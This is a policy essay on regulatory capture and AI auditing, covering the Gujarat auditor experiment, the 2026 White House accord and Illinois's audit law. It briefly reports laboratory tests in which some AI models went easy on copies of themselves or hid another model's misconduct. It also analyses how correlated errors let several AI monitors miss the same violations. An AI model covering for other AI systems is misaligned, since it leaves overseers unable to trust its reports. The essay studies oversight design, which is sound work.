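In Stigler's account, politicians supply regulation to industries in exchange for votes and campaign money. He expected any industry with enough political power to ask for barriers against new competitors. The public usually loses because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and brings four companies $50 million a year each. Each company can afford a team of lobbyists to defend the rule, but a customer has little reason to spend a day fighting it to save $2.

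Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where trucks competed most directly with railroads, and higher where many farmers owned trucks. But industries don't always win. Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980, over the objections of the trucking companies and their drivers' union, and it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

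Under his theory, a leading AI developer might ask for licensing to keep out competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted to exempt smaller projects, which makes that motive less likely. Still, a new company approaching the frontier would need approval from an agency that had probably hired many of its experts from the established developers.

The evidence on staff who move between regulators and industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher on the companies they pursued. Being tough can help a lawyer impress a future employer. Agencies often make departing staff wait a year or two before joining a company they oversaw. An AI specialist's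 knowledge might be out of date by then, so a long wait would discourage good people from applying.

People also move from industry into government. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His background is a good reason to want the task force to publish its reasoning, though it doesn't show that he favors those companies.

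An industry can also capture an agency that depends on it for information. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the work on the agency's behalf. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software later implicated in both of the plane's crashes. Evaluators embedded at an AI company are in a similar position if they learn about its models mainly from its staff.

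An international agency is also vulnerable to pressure from its most powerful members. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, two years after they re-elected him unanimously. Washington accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its 22 percent share of the budget. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. An international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

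Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA when it contradicted American claims about Iraq's nuclear program in 2003. The United States opposed his reappointment in 2005 but gave up after finding almost no support among other members, and he kept his post. An agency's independence may therefore depend on whether enough of its members will defend it in a dispute with its largest member.

A national agency answers to one government, which can pressure it without any help from industry. The US center that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center hired a director in April and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. It has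 stopped publishing reports on how safely models perform, and its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The critics would have a weaker case if the center were still publishing, because outsiders could then see whether its findings had changed.

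### When rivals keep quiet

Rivals who check one another can fail just as badly. Suppose that Plover, the insurer that exposed Harrow, has been inflating its own rainfall figures, and that Harrow knows. If Plover reports Harrow, it earns 50,000 hours of processing time, but Harrow will report Plover in return. If Plover's fraud is worth 3,000 hours a month, then after 17 more months of it Plover will have gained more by staying silent than it would have from the reward.

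The more rivals there are, the harder it is for all of them to stay silent. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that all stay silent is 73 percent with three rivals and 35 percent with ten. This weakens the case for mutual monitoring among frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

Governments have found a good way to break up such arrangements. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered conditional immunity from prosecution to the first company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel. In 1999 the French company Rhône-Poulenc helped expose a worldwide cartel in vitamins and paid no criminal fine, while the Swiss company Roche paid $500 million. A similar offer might tempt Plover to confess first. But immunity is valuable only if someone can punish the companies that stay silent, so this remedy for collusion needs a central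 authority.

In laboratory tests, some AI models have been lenient toward copies of themselves or hidden another model's misconduct, but nobody knows how common this would be among systems rewarded for exposing one another.

A watcher can also fail to report problems because the company it watches pays it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the next year. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

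### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each plant hired its own auditor, often paying less than proper measurements would have cost.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment lasted two years and changed four things:

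1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover honest work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

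The reform made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them. This is strong evidence that the false reports resulted more from how auditors were hired and paid than from their character. The researchers introduced several parts of the reform together, so it is harder to tell which mattered most.

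The experiment shows that private auditors did much better work when a central body assigned them, paid them and re-checked their results. It doesn't show that a government inspectorate would be better than them, because private auditors did the work under both systems. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The same arithmetic would apply to AI. An evaluator who earns $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years risks losing $4 million by writing an honest but damaging report. If someone else assigns next year's client at random, the evaluator risks almost nothing. Re-checking could work too, because a second team can repeat a test on a saved copy of a model. The main obstacle is the supply of evaluators. The Gujarat researchers had plenty of auditors to assign, but with only three or four qualified AI evaluators, each would soon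 be assigned the same developer again.

### Five monitors with one blind spot

Paying several watchers properly is not enough if they all miss the same things. Suppose five AI monitors each catch 40 percent of violations. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given violation is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so together they catch about 92 percent. If they share every blind spot, the other four catch only what the first already caught, so together they still catch 40 percent.

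Two independent monitors would catch 64 percent, so they would be more useful than five identical ones. Most real cases fall between identical and independent. If the five monitors behave like a single monitor for three-quarters of violations and independently for the rest, they would catch 53 percent.

Independence also increases false alarms. If each of five independent monitors wrongly flags 2 percent of honest transactions, almost 10 percent of honest transactions will be flagged at least once. Acting only when two monitors agree would cut false alarms to about 0.4 percent, but it would also cut detection from 92 to 66 percent. If the five monitors were identical, requiring agreement would not reduce false alarms at all, because all five would wrongly flag the same transactions.

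Today's AI models are far from independent, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This is a serious problem for Brin's arena, since its best monitors might also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

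Human watchers also share blind spots. The rating agencies that misjudged mortgage bonds before 2008 all underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. So AI monitors should be compared with human auditors who trained at the same few firms, and they may not look much worse in that comparison.

The easiest improvement is probably to give monitors different evidence. One could read Harrow's records, another check only public rain gauges, and a third interview farmers. Even if all three used the same model, Harrow would have to falsify three kinds of evidence to fool them. An operator should also plant known violations to measure how often the monitors miss the same ones.

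### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of oversight:

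1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Financial auditors at public companies also report to a committee of the board. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to run the SEC.

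Each company hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor's reports go to the company's directors, who have a legal duty to shareholders but not to people a dangerous model might harm. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

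The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

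Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the engineer Shri Narayanan says the accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Zuckerberg has a point. Six competitors rarely agree on anything stricter in one afternoon, and the signatories accepted that the steps might later become law.

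Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, told the Associated Press that he was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on technology and society, wants legal liability and regulation instead. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had previously committed to them, so the accord may have changed less than the ceremony made it seem.

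Auditors have criticized the accord too. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Another auditor warns in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors may benefit from such protection, but Gujarat's experience supports the warning.

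### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It was the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. MeriTalk reports that the bill passed 110–0 in the state's House and 52–5 in its Senate.

The audits are due to begin in 2028 for developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Belfield's. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can make it read documents on site and forbid it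 to take notes.

The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the law, disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. No state body has an explicit right to the full version, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so investigators could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but they would first need a reason to sue, which might appear only in the redacted material.

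| | Gujarat's reformed system | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | Each company | Each developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | Each company | Each developer, whatever the result |
| Who receives the report | The state regulator | The company's board committee | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Independent re-checks | A random sample | Not required | Not required |
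| Penalty for a violation | The regulator could close the plant | None stated | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The Illinois rules bar a developer from paying an auditor more for a favorable report. But the developer can still hire someone else the next year, so the auditor has the same conflict of interest that mattered in Gujarat. The fines are also small, since even for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A $3 million fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain $10 million by hiding a problem, even if the developer was certain to be caught.

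The audit also checks whether a developer complies with the law, which includes following the safety framework it wrote for itself. So an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had kept weak promises. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience or financial independence.

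Supporters can fairly reply that the law gives outsiders something to read every year and a named person to blame if it is wrong. The governor's office calls it the strongest AI accountability framework in the country. Pritzker said Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Trump administration objects to state AI laws, arguing that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Illinois has partly answered that objection by letting developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, if one is created.

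Illinois legislators could bring the law much closer to the Gujarat model without replacing it. The state will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. It could raise that fee, use it to pay the auditors, and assign auditors to developers itself.

### Safety talks or a cartel

The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Eleven days earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging a similar kind of coordination. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. On this view, customers are paying for products that competitors have agreed to improve more slowly than they could.

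Companies have used safety as a cover for collusion before, which makes the theory less strange. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced smog. The carmakers, who had presented their cooperation as a way to share research on cleaner cars, settled without admitting guilt. Good intentions are also a weak defense for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to forbid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

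But the subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed. Competitors who behave alike have not necessarily colluded, and several executives can say publicly that AI is moving too fast because each believes it. The timing also doesn't fit a successful cartel, since Anthropic announced its delay the day after Google DeepMind had celebrated a leap in its Gemini models.

Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about useful conversations. Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

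They are probably right, since much of the most useful cooperation doesn't require companies to limit competition. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the faults they found, which gave customers more information and made collusion harder. Sharing details of a hacking incident has the same effect. But an agreement about how fast to train models directly limits what customers can buy, however good the reason. The companies could avoid most of the legal risk by asking Congress to impose the limit. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961, when it ruled for railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers.

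Stigler would have worried about the antitrust waiver the AI companies asked for so they could discuss safety. In 1948 Congress let railroads and trucking companies set rates together, free from antitrust law, as long as the Interstate Commerce Commission approved the arrangements. For the next three decades, the commission helped protect them from price competition. A waiver for AI safety talks could avoid that outcome by covering test results and incident reports but not prices or release dates, requiring the companies to publish what they discussed, and expiring after two years unless Congress renewed it.
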